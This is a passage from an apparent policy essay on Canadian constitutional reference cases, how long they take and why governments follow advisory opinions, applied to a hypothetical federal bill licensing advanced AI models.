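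The most serious doubt is whether test results carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicted. But even if practical ability doubled at a third of METR's rate, it would triple in seventeen months, enough to make a fixed threshold misleading.

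Suppose the example bill required a licence for any model with a time horizon above 100 hours. If the cabinet referred it now, no public model would need one. At METR's pace, the leading models would pass 100 hours in the seventh month, about when the last province was filing its argument. By the seventeenth month they would be at seven times the threshold, and every developer less than about ten months behind the leaders would need a licence too. Ministers might have defended the bill as a burden on a few very advanced companies, and the judges would be reading evidence about the costs to a much smaller group than the bill then covered.

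### Making the wait shorter or safer

Parliament could amend the *Supreme Court Act* to require an answer within, say, nine months, which is shorter than any reference in the table but longer than the two quick ones. Judges might resent a very tight deadline as interference, and if they ran out of time they could decline a question for lack of information. Without an amendment, Ottawa can save time by asking for an early hearing and filing its evidence on the first day instead of using the twelve weeks the rules allow. It could also send the purely legal questions first, though it would then have to wait again for answers to the rest.

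Interim rules would reduce the danger of waiting. Duties to publish safety plans and report incidents would be the safest legally, since they intrude much less than a licence and would probably survive a negative opinion on licensing. They would also produce evidence for the reference. Ministers could ask developers to accept voluntary testing as well, but a company could withdraw as soon as testing became inconvenient.

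A temporary licence is a bolder option. In 1976 the Court upheld wage and price controls as a response to an emergency, asking only whether Parliament had a rational basis to believe one existed. The government would have to show that AI posed a crisis now, and the law would need an end date. A cabinet would find it awkward to claim an emergency after spending a year preparing a reference on a draft law.

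If the cabinet could set the threshold by regulation, ministers could raise it while the judges deliberated without changing the bill, which would address the 100-hour problem. Justice Côté's objection in the greenhouse gas reference, that a cabinet should not have a free hand over a law's reach, would still apply. The bill could answer that objection by stating what the threshold is for and what evidence ministers must publish before changing it. A formula would need fewer decisions. For example, the licence could apply only to models within six months of the most capable one on the market. But this formula would exempt older models that were still dangerous, so the bill would also need a separate test for specific hazards.

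The bill could also require the cabinet to go back to the Court if an assumption behind the first opinion stopped being true. Growth in capability alone should not trigger a new reference. If the cabinet had to send one each time AI models' time horizons doubled, it would send four more before the Court had answered the first.

### References as a way to delay

A government that would rather not act can use a reference to delay. The added marriage question moved the hearing past the June 2004 federal election, which was convenient for a governing party whose members disagreed about same-sex marriage, though the record does not prove that this was the reason. A cabinet can also gain time by announcing a reference and filing it later. The federal government announced the securities reference on 16 October 2009, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Reference Case to Confirm Constitutionality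 of Federal Securities Regulation* (2009). It filed the reference seven months later, and the opinion came 26 months after the announcement.

Opponents of a law can also use references to delay it. Quebec asked its appeal court about the federal plans for the Senate. By Puddister's account, which Macfarlane summarises, that request held up the bill and forced Ottawa to send questions to the Supreme Court. The Quebec court gave its opinion on 24 October 2013, less than three weeks before the Supreme Court hearing. An AI developer could urge a province that wanted its investment to delay a federal AI bill in the same way.

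How well a reference works depends on when it is made. Alberta's references did not suspend the Impact Assessment Act, so a province that referred an AI law already in force would create uncertainty but would not stop the regulator. Referring a bill gives ministers a respectable reason to put off the vote. When a cabinet refers its own draft, the whole process waits for the court, and a minister under pressure from AI companies could present the delay as respect for the constitution.

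Outsiders can judge a cabinet's intentions by its preparation. Ministers who want an answer will attach a complete bill, file their evidence early, keep the questions unchanged and impose interim reporting duties. They can also tell Parliament when they will bring the bill to a vote if the Court has not answered by then. A cabinet that refers a vague plan, asks for extensions and proposes no interim measures is probably content to wait.

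## What governments do with the answer

An advisory opinion does not change the law by itself. The cabinet that receives one can go ahead with its bill, drop it, amend it or negotiate a joint scheme with the provinces. If the opinion came from a provincial court, either side can appeal to the Supreme Court of Canada. The Supreme Court's own opinions cannot be appealed. If the only problem the judges found is that the bill infringes certain Charter rights, the legislature can still enact it by using the notwithstanding clause.

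### Going ahead: same-sex marriage

The Supreme Court's December 2004 opinion gave the federal government most of what it wanted on same-sex marriage. Prime Minister Paul Martin's minority government introduced a bill in February 2005, the House of Commons passed it by 158 votes to 133 in June, and it became law on 20 July.

The drafters kept the section that the judges had approved and rewrote the rejected one, which dealt with religious officials who refuse to perform a marriage. The draft had stated that nothing in the Act affected the officials' freedom to refuse. The final section begins "It is recognized that" they are free to refuse, so it acknowledges a freedom that exists outside the Act rather than granting one. The drafters of an AI bill could do the same with a promise that hospitals may keep using unlicensed models, though the wording would give hospitals no protection they did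 not already have.

The political argument continued. The judges had declined to say whether the old opposite-sex definition was constitutional, and the opposition leader, Stephen Harper, proposed to restore it. More than 130 law professors replied that Parliament would need the notwithstanding clause to do so. Harper became prime minister in 2006 and asked the Commons to reopen the question, but members voted 175 to 123 against doing so. Similarly, a favourable opinion on the example bill would let ministers tell Parliament that the licence was lawful, but they would still need to persuade a majority that it was good policy.

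### Dropping the plan: Senate reform

In April 2014 Canada's Supreme Court unanimously advised that Parliament alone could not set fixed terms for senators or create elections to advise the prime minister on Senate appointments. Both changes needed the consent of at least seven provinces with at least half the country's population, and abolishing the Senate needed the consent of every province. Harper announced the same day that the government would not pursue reform, saying that the provinces did not agree on it and nobody wanted more constitutional talks.

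Harper's successor, Justin Trudeau, made a change that needed no provincial consent. Since 2016 an independent board has recommended Senate candidates to the prime minister, who can ignore its advice.

A cabinet would be most likely to drop an AI licence if the Court found that only the provinces could impose one, and the provinces did not want to. It could then use powers that nobody disputes, for example by refusing to buy AI systems for federal departments unless the developer had passed an independent safety audit. That would influence companies that wanted federal contracts but would not stop anyone else from releasing a dangerous model.

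### Negotiating: securities regulation

When the Supreme Court rejected the draft securities statute in 2011, it said that Parliament could deal with risks to the whole financial system and that the two levels of government could cooperate on the rest. In September 2013 Ottawa, Ontario and British Columbia agreed to create a joint regulator, and several smaller provinces and Yukon joined later. Under the plan, each participating province would pass the same law on everyday securities business, Parliament would pass a separate law on systemic risk, and the joint regulator would enforce both.

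Quebec, which had stayed out of the plan, referred it to its own appeal court and won there in 2017. The Supreme Court unanimously approved the plan in November 2018, almost seven years after it rejected Ottawa's first attempt. But the regulator never opened. The organisation preparing to launch it suspended work in March 2021, and the provinces still regulate securities separately.

Ottawa could negotiate a similar arrangement for AI, in which provinces pass identical rules for ordinary commercial models and Parliament licenses models that could cause mass harm. The securities plan shows that such a division can be lawful, but also that governments may be slow to set it up. The same delay would matter far more for AI, which has no existing provincial regulators to rely on in the meantime, so Ottawa would need interim reporting duties in force before it started negotiating.

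### Amending: the impact assessment references

Many projects that federal officials review under the Impact Assessment Act, such as mines, are mainly under provincial control but may harm things that Parliament protects, such as fisheries. Alberta's appeal court found the whole Act invalid in 2022, and Ottawa appealed.

In October 2023 the Supreme Court of Canada found the main part of the Act invalid by five votes to two. It upheld a smaller part that covered projects on federal land, outside Canada or with federal funding. The majority found two faults in the main part. First, officials had to consider a long list of factors, many of them unrelated to federal powers, and the Act did not say how those factors should determine the result. A decision about whether a mine's harm to fisheries was acceptable could therefore become a decision about whether the mine was a good idea. Second, the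 Act defined federal effects too broadly. It could bar a company from causing "a change" to fish habitat, even a trivial or beneficial one.

Ottawa accepted the opinion the same day. Like the Alberta opinion before it, this one left the whole Act in legal effect, as the law firm Gowling WLG noted. Thirteen days later the environment minister, Steven Guilbeault, announced interim guidance to limit how officials would use the Act (Government of Canada, 2023). He would stop adding projects to the list for review. The federal assessment agency would give its view on whether each of the 23 projects already under review affected a federal matter, and it invited companies to keep supplying information. An AI regulator in the same position could keep reviewing licence applications but tell each developer whether its model posed the sort of danger that Parliament may regulate.

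The energy minister, Jonathan Wilkinson, thought the government could fix the Act in a "relatively surgical way", according to S&P Global. Parliament passed the amendments in a budget bill, and they took effect on 20 June 2024, eight months after the opinion. The table draws on the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *The amended Impact Assessment Act* (2024) and adds the question drafters of an AI licence would face at each point.

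| Decision | Act of 2019 | After the 2024 amendments | Question for an AI licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which projects need review | Those on a list, plus any the minister added because of federal effects or public concern | The minister can add a project only if it may have adverse federal effects that are more than negligible | Which models need a licence? |
| Whether to require a full review | Officials weighed many factors equally | Officials must first find that such effects are possible | Which applications need a full safety review? |
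| Whether to let the project proceed | Ministers weighed the public interest, including many non-federal factors | Ministers must first find significant adverse federal effects, then decide whether they are justified | When may the regulator refuse? |
| What counts as a federal effect | Any change to listed matters, good or bad | Adverse changes that are more than negligible | Which harms count? |

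The agency announced that the amended Act restored certainty. Brad Gilmour, a lawyer who had helped argue Alberta's case in 2023, thought the amendments inadequate, according to *Bare minimum amendments to Impact Assessment Act ‘do little’* from the Canadian Energy Centre, which promotes Alberta's oil and gas industry. The province agreed with him. Premier Danielle Smith gave Ottawa four weeks to respond to Alberta's concerns, and on 28 November 2024 the province referred the amended Act to its appeal court.

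The court found in October 2026, by four to one, that the Act was still unconstitutional. According to The Canadian Press, the majority accepted some of the changes but thought Ottawa could still stop a provincial project over even the smallest effect on a federal matter. It also objected that officials could attach conditions to the whole project or prohibit it indefinitely, rather than control only the federal effects. The amendments had mostly narrowed Ottawa's grounds for intervening, but much of the majority's criticism concerned what Ottawa could do after intervening.

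Ottawa complied with the 2023 opinion, if compliance means stopping or changing what the judges found invalid. Experts disagree about whether it changed enough. Chalifour and Wright, who teach environmental law, think many of the amendments went further than the Supreme Court required, while Alberta's government called the amendments minor.

### Lessons for drafting an AI licence

The Supreme Court's 2023 opinion contains something close to drafting instructions. The majority said that officials may select projects for review based on potential effects, since they cannot have proof before the assessment. Officials may also consider a wide range of facts during the review, but the final decision must depend on the harms within federal jurisdiction.

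Parliament could therefore require a licence for any model that might cause mass harm and let the regulator collect information about all the model's uses. But it should let the regulator refuse a licence only because of the danger that gives Parliament its authority. If the regulator could also refuse because a model might displace workers or give poor legal advice, the judges could conclude that the bill was really about AI in general.

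The Alberta opinion also suggests a limit on remedies. If a model were dangerous only because it could help design pathogens, the regulator might have to require safeguards against that use before it could prohibit release. The bill could require the regulator to impose the narrowest effective condition and to refuse a licence only when no condition would work. Refusal would be easier to defend if the developer planned to publish the model's weights, because users can remove safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

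These limits matter most if Parliament's authority covers only some effects of an AI model. The Supreme Court distinguished this kind of authority from federal control over an activity itself, such as nuclear power, which Parliament may regulate much more freely. If the Court accepted that the release of highly dangerous models was a national concern in its own right, the regulator would have more freedom. Drafters cannot know before the opinion whether the Court will accept this, so referring the narrower version is safer.

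Ottawa's lawyers also told Alberta's court that the 2019 scheme should be judged valid or invalid as a whole, and the court found all of it invalid. They abandoned that position before the Supreme Court, which upheld the smaller part. Government lawyers defending an AI bill should argue from the start that its reporting duties can remain valid even if its licensing requirement is not.

The Supreme Court also criticised Ottawa for relying on a broad phrase about effects that cross provincial borders without offering evidence that the subject met the test for national concern. Alberta had submitted ministers' letters that treated greenhouse gas emissions alone as a reason to call a project's effects unacceptable, and the majority cited them to show how broadly ministers read their power. If an AI minister told reporters that the licence would also protect jobs, a province could use the remark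 in the same way.

Finally, ministers cannot count on judges to assume that officials will use a broad power carefully, so the limits on that power have to be in the bill. In the 2021 greenhouse gas reference, the majority was partly reassured that courts could review officials' decisions later. But in 2023 the majority held that the prospect of such review cannot save a law that exceeds Parliament's powers.

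### Whether Ottawa should have appealed

Ottawa decided to amend the Act again instead of appealing the October 2026 opinion, but the environment minister's office did not say when it would publish its proposals, according to The Canadian Press.

Chalifour and Wright object that Ottawa accepted a narrow view of federal power. They find the Supreme Court's 2021 and 2023 references hard to reconcile, although Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote the majority reasons in both. In 2021 the Court emphasised that both levels of government must be able to act on a shared problem, and in 2023 it read broad environmental language with suspicion. An appeal would have let the Court explain how the two opinions fit together.

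Wright put the criticism more sharply in CBA National's *An abdication of constitutional authority* (2026), saying that Ottawa was trading long-term legal certainty for short-term political convenience. Wright warned that a later government might read federal power more broadly and restart the conflict. The environmental law charity Ecojustice also said the decision not to appeal created uncertainty (Carolino, *Ecojustice laments feds’ refusal to appeal Alberta impact assessment ruling*, 2026). These critics all want a strong federal role in environmental protection, which an appeal might have secured.

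Past appeals give their argument some support. Since 1990, the Supreme Court has upheld more of a federal law than a provincial court had in at least six references, on the goods and services tax, assisted reproduction, the second securities draft, genetic testing, the carbon tax and the original Impact Assessment Act. But the Court agreed with provincial judges that Ottawa's first securities draft and its Senate bill were invalid. An appeal in 2026 would have had a reasonable chance of at least partial success.

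The case for Ottawa's choice is mainly political and practical. In November 2025 Ottawa and Alberta agreed to negotiate a single assessment process for each project, according to ABLawg (2026), and by October 2026 they were partners in a planned oil pipeline to the west coast. Another new law let Ottawa exempt selected projects from a dozen federal statutes, and Bill C-39 would move pipeline reviews to the federal energy regulator. Ministers had little reason to spend up to a year and a half defending an Act they were already working around.

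An appeal also carried a legal risk, because if the Supreme Court had agreed with Alberta's judges, their view would have carried the Court's authority across the country. Alexandria Pike, who speaks for the Canadian Bar Association's environmental lawyers, told CBA National that the decision might not lead to a wave of challenges, and was more worried about Bill C-39.

A second amendment may not end the dispute. Alberta's justice minister, Mickey Amery, expects a "major overhaul" that eliminates all federal interference in infrastructure projects within a province, according to the Government of Alberta. The court's majority did not go that far, accepting that Parliament may have the power to create an assessment scheme alongside provincial rules. If Ottawa amends the Act less than Alberta wants, the province can refer the Act to the courts a third time. Bill C-39 would not avoid the problem,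 because the energy regulator would still apply parts of the same Act.

Ottawa's choice not to appeal is defensible for a law that it had already amended once and was partly replacing. It would be a worse choice for a new AI licence. The Supreme Court has explained at length how Parliament may regulate large projects, but it has never ruled on federal power over AI. If one provincial court found the licence invalid and Ottawa did not appeal, every later AI bill would start from that court's view, even though judges in other provinces might have disagreed. Ottawa should therefore appeal such a ruling. In the meantime, it could amend or suspend the doubtful provisions and keep the reporting duties in force.

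### Overriding the judges

The notwithstanding clause covers freedom of expression, so Parliament could pass the example bill even if the Supreme Court advised that requiring a licence to publish model weights unjustifiably limited that right. An override lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it.

Alberta's experience shows that the clause cannot fix a division of powers problem. In 2000 the province used it to protect a law defining marriage as between a man and a woman. The Supreme Court's 2004 opinion confirmed that only Parliament can decide who may marry, so Alberta had to issue licences to same-sex couples once the federal law passed.

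Ministers would need separate answers on Parliament's authority and on Charter rights to know which faults the notwithstanding clause could cover. Using the clause would also be awkward for ministers who had referred the bill to show that they respected the constitution. If they did use it, investors would have to plan for a licence that might lapse after five years.

### Reading a mixed or divided opinion

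People can accurately describe one opinion in very different ways. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2023), written by the Court's communications staff, called the impact assessment scheme "largely unconstitutional". The Government of Canada's *Statement by Ministers Guilbeault and Virani* (2023) stressed that the judges agreed Ottawa could legislate on the subject. In *Supreme Court opinion lays a pathway for government* (2023), WWF-Canada, a conservation group that had taken part in the case, said the opinion offered a way to repair the law.

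A cabinet should read the judges' answer to its question before their general remarks. In the reference on the Impact Assessment Act, the majority had no doubt that Parliament could enact some form of impact assessment, but it still found the Act unconstitutional in part. Likewise, judges could write that Parliament may protect Canadians from dangerous AI without approving a particular licensing scheme.

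Governments need to count the votes for each provision and each reason. The court split evenly in the assisted reproduction reference, so Justice Thomas Cromwell, writing alone, decided which provisions survived. A government defending an AI licence could cite the "reasoned apprehension of harm" standard from the genetic testing reference, but could not call it the majority's view, since only three judges relied on it. Four judges of Alberta's appeal court found the original Impact Assessment Act invalid in 2022, but one of them did not join the passage that compared the Act to expropriation.

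Drafters can rely most on the points on which all the judges agree. In 2023 all seven accepted that Parliament could require impact assessments but disagreed about whether the Act went too far, which was a good reason to redraft it rather than abandon it. A court's approval of a provision that nobody attacked is weaker evidence that the provision is valid, because a future opponent might raise an argument the judges had not heard. The majority upheld the smaller part of the Act partly because no one had seriously challenged it. The same could happen in an AI reference if everyone concentrated on the licence and barely discussed the incident-reporting duty.

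A dissent in a provincial court can help a cabinet decide whether to appeal by showing whether the other side has a respectable argument. Justice Sheila Greckol, who dissented in Alberta in 2022, thought the whole Act was valid. The Supreme Court did not uphold the whole Act, but it agreed that Parliament could enact a scheme of that type.

### Whether references encourage judges to invent rules

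Macfarlane, a political scientist, argues that references encourage judges to invent rules. Several rules from references do not appear in the constitution's text. In the 1998 secession reference, the Supreme Court held that if a clear majority of Quebecers voted to leave in response to a clear question, the rest of Canada would have to negotiate. In the Senate reference, it held that advisory elections would amend the constitution by changing its "architecture", even though the wording on appointments would stay the same.

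Justice Gérard La Forest made a related complaint in a 1997 dissent. In a group of cases that included two references from Prince Edward Island, the majority required provinces to have independent commissions make recommendations on judges' pay. La Forest objected that the Court was settling the matter without having heard substantial argument on it.

A reference makes it easier for judges to comment on matters beyond the legal question. In a lawsuit, judges need to decide only enough to resolve the dispute. In a reference, a government may ask them a broad question with no particular facts to limit the answer, and they may go beyond even that question. In 2022 Alberta's appeal court called the Impact Assessment Act a wrecking ball to constitutional rights and the economy, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Wrecking ball*. Richard Lindgren, a lawyer for environmental groups that had defended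 the Act, complained in CBA National's *Advisory opining* that the court had commented on political, social and economic issues the government had not asked about. Andrew Bernstein, of the law firm Torys, suspected that the judges chose their language deliberately, to show the Supreme Court how strongly people in the west felt.

Judges create rules in ordinary cases too. The five indicators for the Canadian Parliament's general trade power come from a leasing company's lawsuit against General Motors. In a 2016 drug prosecution, the Supreme Court of Canada set ceilings of 18 and 30 months on criminal proceedings, and neither number appears in the Charter. Governments also tend to refer questions that the constitution does not clearly answer, so the judges would probably have had to develop the law whenever the issue reached them.

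Judges can also show restraint in a reference. In the 2023 opinion, the majority refused to read the word "significant" into the Act because Parliament had not put it there. It declined to rule on Alberta's alternative argument that provincial projects were immune from the federal law because it did not need to. It also said that it was not the Court's role to direct Parliament on the way forward.

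The charge is therefore strongest when the question is broad and the legal text gives little guidance, as it would be for a general question about AI. If the cabinet asked whether Parliament may regulate artificial intelligence, the judges might have to create a test for a whole technology that later governments would have to live with. If the cabinet attached the example bill and asked about the licence, the judges could apply their existing tests for trade, criminal law and national concern. AI companies and provinces that took part could also urge the Court to decide no more than the bill required.

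## Why governments follow opinions that do not bind them

Canada's federal government accepted the Supreme Court's 2023 opinion on the Impact Assessment Act on the day it came out, although the opinion had no legal force. Canadian governments usually follow such opinions. Puddister found no documented case of a government "flagrantly ignoring" one.

That record does not rule out grudging obedience. Governments have been slow to act and have made changes that opponents thought too small, as Alberta said of Ottawa's amendments to the same Act. Puddister counted judges' answers, not governments' responses, so nobody seems to have checked compliance case by case. Still, open defiance of a high court would be hard to hide. Poirier (2019) writes in *Les avis consultatifs au Canada* that politicians have never rejected an opinion on the ground that it was only advice.

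Governments have had fewer chances to defy advisory opinions than the number of references suggests. When judges uphold a law, the government that passed it has no adverse opinion to follow, and a province that challenged it must comply because the law itself is binding. Puddister traced 209 references up to 2017. Courts found legislation invalid in over a third of them, so governments had roughly seventy chances to press on with a law despite the opinion.

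In the 2013 reference about one of Quebec's seats on the Supreme Court of Canada, the Court advised that Prime Minister Harper's choice, Marc Nadon, was not eligible. According to Poirier, the government made its disagreement known but still appointed someone else.

Alberta came closest to defiance in 1942, in an episode that Rubin describes. A provincial law barred creditors from suing for most debts without a permit from a provincial board, and the Supreme Court advised that the law was invalid. Alberta then passed another law freezing the lawsuits until sixty days after the Privy Council dealt with an appeal. The province referred the new law to its own court, which found it invalid. The chief justice called the freeze "a complete setting at nought" of the Supreme Court's judgment. Rubin points out that Alberta would not have needed a new law if it had regarded the opinion as mere advice.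 But the province was also trying to keep benefiting from a law that judges had found invalid.

### What later courts would do

The simplest explanation is that a government that ignores an opinion will probably lose the next case. Anyone prosecuted under the law can challenge it, and the challenge may reach the judges who gave the opinion. Justice Taschereau wrote in 1894 that the Court's answers "will bind no one, not even those who put them", and that anyone could still go to court in the usual way. Such a case could come back to his own court.

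If governments follow opinions for this reason, they should defer more to the Supreme Court than to a provincial court it might overrule, and be more willing to test an old opinion than a recent one. Ottawa's conduct mostly fits this pattern. It appealed Alberta's 2022 opinion on the Impact Assessment Act but accepted the Supreme Court's immediately. Its decision not to appeal the 2026 opinion is an exception, though by then it had political reasons to settle with Alberta.

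Courts rarely depart from their advisory opinions. Writing in 1960, Rubin found only one case since 1891 in which a court had repudiated an earlier opinion, when an Ontario judge declined in 1912 to follow the Supreme Court on Sunday labour. The Supreme Court also reversed its position on prostitution laws in 2013. A cabinet that enacted a law against the Court's advice would be relying on the courts to make another rare exception.

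Fear of the next lawsuit also helps explain why governments follow advisory opinions but feel free to ignore the reports of commissions of inquiry, a puzzle that Mathen raises and Poirier thinks nobody has solved. A commission may hear dozens of witnesses, and a judge often leads it. Commissioners and former judges may know as much law as the Court does, but they will not decide the next lawsuit. Three former Supreme Court justices gave their views on Nadon's eligibility, and the sitting judges did not adopt them.

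Lower courts strengthen the effect because they have long treated reference opinions as precedent. In 1907 an Ontario appeal judge noted that the Privy Council had called one of its own advisory opinions a "judgment". In 1945 Justice Rinfret of the Supreme Court wrote that the judges should regard such an opinion as "binding upon this Court". In 1957, however, the Court held that a reference about a railway's taxes had not finally settled the dispute between the railway and several towns, though it agreed with the earlier opinion.

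Judges sometimes word their opinions as though they were orders. In 1985 the Supreme Court advised that Manitoba's laws were invalid because the province had not enacted them in both English and French. It then temporarily kept the laws in force so that the province would not be left without any. Poirier observes that if the judges had thought they were only giving advice, they could have left politicians to find a solution.

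If governments obey advisory opinions because of precedent, they should obey most when a policy depends on the courts. Suppose the Supreme Court advised that Parliament had no power to license AI models, and Parliament enacted the example bill anyway. A developer who released a model without a licence could cite the opinion at trial, and the judge would almost certainly follow it, so the regulator could not collect a fine. Precedent gives ministers much less reason to obey when they can carry out a plan without the courts.

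### Votes and standing

A government that ignores an opinion from the country's highest court gives its opponents an easy line of attack. It also weakens the protection that it may later need from a favourable opinion. Cabinets often refer a law to the court because a favourable opinion will protect it from critics, but such an opinion would offer little protection if governments followed only the ones they liked.

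Following an advisory opinion can even help a government politically. Puddister (2019), in *The Canadian Reference Power*, finds clear support for the idea that governments use references to avoid blame and claim credit. In the 1930s, William Lyon Mackenzie King's government inherited social and labour laws from its predecessor. Repealing the laws would have made the government look hostile to unions, so it referred them to the Supreme Court, expecting and wanting the judges to find that they exceeded federal powers.

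If votes and standing explain the record, governments should be most tempted to defy an opinion when the policy is popular and the judges are unpopular. There is little Canadian evidence on this because no government has openly defied an opinion. Voters seem to care about more than legality, though. In 1990 Prime Minister Brian Mulroney appointed eight extra senators to get an unpopular sales tax through the Senate. British Columbia asked its appeal court whether the power to do this still existed, and the court said it did. According to Puddister, public anger over the tax and the appointments still contributed to the heavy defeat of Mulroney's party in 1993. Voters might likewise forgive a government for an unlawful act they support.

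### A point on which rivals can settle

Richard McAdams and Tom Ginsburg argued in *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (2004), a study of international courts, that a court can influence behaviour without any power to enforce its rulings. Under the expressive theory of law, to which their work belongs, a public ruling changes what each side expects the other to do, which may be enough to end a dispute.

Suppose Ottawa and a province both claim the same power. If both insist, the dispute drags on and each gets nothing. If one insists and the other gives way, the first gets 6 points and the second gets 2. Each side wants to insist if the other will give way, but would rather give way than have both insist, so each has to guess what the other will do.

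After a court opinion in the province's favour, Ottawa expects the province to insist, and the province knows this. Ottawa therefore gives way and takes its 2 points, even if it thinks the judges were wrong and does not fear a later lawsuit.

This should work best when the opinion is clear and both sides would suffer from deadlock. It should work poorly when one side can live with deadlock, or when only one side has to act. The final bargain should also be close to the opinion, but it isn't always. In 1984 the Supreme Court advised that Ottawa, not Newfoundland, had jurisdiction over a disputed area of the continental shelf. A year later, after a change of government in Ottawa, the two agreed to share the revenue and management of offshore resources, so Ottawa gave up part of what it had won. Puddister concludes from this and similar cases that litigation cannot produce cooperation unless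 governments are willing to compromise.

### Loyalty to the constitution

Each explanation so far assumes that ministers weigh the consequences of ignoring an opinion. Mathen looks to the nature of authority for an explanation. Formally, a reference opinion gives officials no independent reason to comply, yet they act as though it did.

According to Poirier, Mathen draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that the main feature of law is its authority. People weigh advice and may reject it, but they do what an accepted authority requires without weighing the matter again. Mathen thinks Canadian officials treat reference opinions as authority, partly because the courts handle references so much like appeals, with opposing lawyers, written reasons and dissents. Macfarlane quotes Mathen's description of this attitude as "fidelity to a special idea", namely that a higher law binds everyone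 in a constitutional society.

Officials who felt this loyalty would obey even when defiance would have no consequences and they thought the judges were wrong. The government's compliance in the Nadon case, despite its disagreement, is consistent with such loyalty, but equally consistent with fear of losing the next case, because the same judges would have heard any challenge to the appointment.

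Macfarlane questions how far all politicians share this loyalty. He also leaves open whether courts should have the last word on the constitution, especially when they answer abstract questions. A minister who believed the judges had misread the constitution could defy them out of loyalty to it.

Mathen describes the cabinet and the courts as equals who depend on each other. Poirier doubts that this explains why the cabinet always follows the courts' opinions. She finds it more convincing that the judges' skill and independence give their opinions weight. She also suggests that obedience may have become a stable expectation that everyone plans around, or even a constitutional convention.

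To decide whether a constitutional convention exists, the Supreme Court considers whether there are precedents, whether the politicians involved believed they were bound, and whether there is a reason for the rule. There are plenty of precedents for obeying reference opinions, and a reason is easy to find, since governments need some way to settle constitutional disputes. Belief is much harder to establish, because a minister who obeys out of self-interest will talk about respect for the Court in public, just as one who felt bound would.

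### Do governments ask only when they can accept either answer?

A sceptic would say that the record proves little because cabinets choose which questions to refer. If they avoid questions that might produce answers they could not accept, they can follow the opinions with almost no difficulty.

Some cases support the sceptic. In 1970 Manitoba objected to how other provinces protected their farmers. It drew up an egg-marketing scheme modelled on Quebec's and referred it to court, hoping judges would find it invalid. They did, and the governments then negotiated national marketing schemes. British Columbia's government promised voters that it would fight the expansion of an oil pipeline. It asked its appeal court whether it could require permits for heavy oil, and lost there in 2019 and later in the Supreme Court. Puddister thinks the reference still helped the government politically, because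 it could say it had tried everything.

Governments also avoid references they might regret. Canada's federal cabinet decided not to refer Quebec's "padlock law", which let the province lock up buildings used for communist propaganda, because the legal question was uncertain and Ottawa did not want a confrontation with Quebec. It did refer Alberta's banking laws, where it could more easily predict a win. In 1937 Ottawa had offered to refer an earlier group of Alberta laws if the province would suspend them in the meantime. Premier William Aberhart refused, and Ottawa annulled the laws within a week.

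References that provinces bring against Ottawa are a fairer test, because Ottawa does not choose the question and may have a great deal to lose. Provinces brought 26 of these between 1949 and mid-2020, and if the sceptic were right, Ottawa should have ignored some of the ones it lost. Puddister's statement that no one has documented flagrant defiance covers these cases too.

One advisory opinion concerned a natural gas tax that Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau's government planned to impose in the early 1980s. Alberta asked its appeal court whether the tax could lawfully apply to gas the province owned, since the constitution exempts provincial property from taxation. Alberta won there and, by a divided vote, in the Supreme Court. It also reached an agreement with Ottawa that left out the export tax on gas, raised fuel prices and confirmed provincial authority over resources. A constitutional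 amendment later strengthened that authority.

The opinion was one of several sources of pressure on Ottawa, since Alberta had also cut oil production and withheld approval for two large oil projects. Ottawa also does not accept every provincial court's opinion. When British Columbia's court advised in 1990 that Ottawa could not limit its payments under a welfare agreement, Ottawa appealed and won. These cases suggest that Ottawa complies once it has run out of appeals, whoever asked the question. Choosing the questions in its own references makes those opinions easier for Ottawa to follow, but it cannot explain why Ottawa also complies in references brought by provinces.

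### Patriation, the hardest test

In 1980 the core of Canada's constitution was still a British statute, and only the British Parliament could make major changes to it. Trudeau planned to ask Britain for a final set of amendments, including the Charter, despite the objections of eight provinces.

In September 1981, the Supreme Court answered the references that three of those provinces had brought. The judges advised, by seven to two, that no law required provincial consent and, by six to three, that constitutional convention required a "substantial degree" of it. They did not say how many provinces that meant. The federal government then returned to bargaining, and in November it reached an agreement with every province except Quebec.

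This case is hard to explain if governments obey because they expect to lose in court. The judges had just said that the plan was legal and that they would not enforce the convention, so neither precedent nor a later lawsuit on the same point could have stopped it. The provinces had asked the question, so Ottawa had not picked one it was happy to lose.

Votes and standing explain more of why governments follow these opinions. After the opinion, Trudeau's opponents could cite the Court in calling the plan improper. Trudeau also needed the British Parliament to pass the amendments, and its members now had a respectable reason to hesitate.

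The opinion also gave both sides a reason to compromise. Ottawa knew that its plan would look illegitimate, and the provinces knew that Ottawa could lawfully go ahead without them. "Substantial" was vague, but the support of two provinces was evidently too little and unanimity was unnecessary. The final agreement had the support of nine provinces.

Loyalty to the constitution may have played a part, but it isn't needed to explain the result. Ottawa sought as much consent as the judges had asked for and went ahead without Quebec. Quebec then asked whether convention gave it a veto. The Supreme Court said no in 1982, when the new constitution was already in force. The earlier opinion had helped to bring most of the governments together but left Quebec, which had the strongest objection, outside the agreement.

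Puddister notes that everyone already accepted that the amendments would affect provincial powers, so the provinces wanted the Court's support more than legal clarity. This is partly why critics objected to the judges answering a question about political practice at all. The case is the best evidence that an opinion can influence a government even when it cannot be enforced, but it is a single case, and Ottawa might have resumed talks for other reasons.

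### How the Court defended its advisory role in 1998

The Privy Council upheld references in 1912 partly because governments were free to ignore the answers. If governments never ignore them, the Court is in effect deciding constitutional questions for a government without a lawsuit, which weakens that justification for the procedure.

The issue came up when the federal government asked the Supreme Court whether Quebec could secede unilaterally. Quebec's government refused to take part, so the Court appointed an amicus to argue its side. The amicus argued that the Court's role had changed greatly since 1912 and that advising governments no longer fit that role. The amicus also argued that section 101 of the Constitution Act, 1867 lets Parliament create a "general court of appeal", and that the Supreme Court would not be acting as one in a federal reference because no lower court hears the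 case first.

The Canadian judges answered that an appeal court may, in exceptional cases, hear a matter that no lower court has heard, as the English Court of Appeal and the US Supreme Court do. Puddister finds the American comparison weak, because the US constitution expressly gives its Supreme Court the power to hear some cases first. The judges also held that nothing in Canada's constitution bars a court from doing legal work other than deciding disputes.

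Ottawa asked, among other questions, whether international law gave Quebec a right to secede. The amicus objected that a Canadian court could not act as an international tribunal. The Supreme Court of Canada replied that it was acting as a national court, advising on the legal rights and obligations of Quebec's institutions, which are part of the Canadian legal order.

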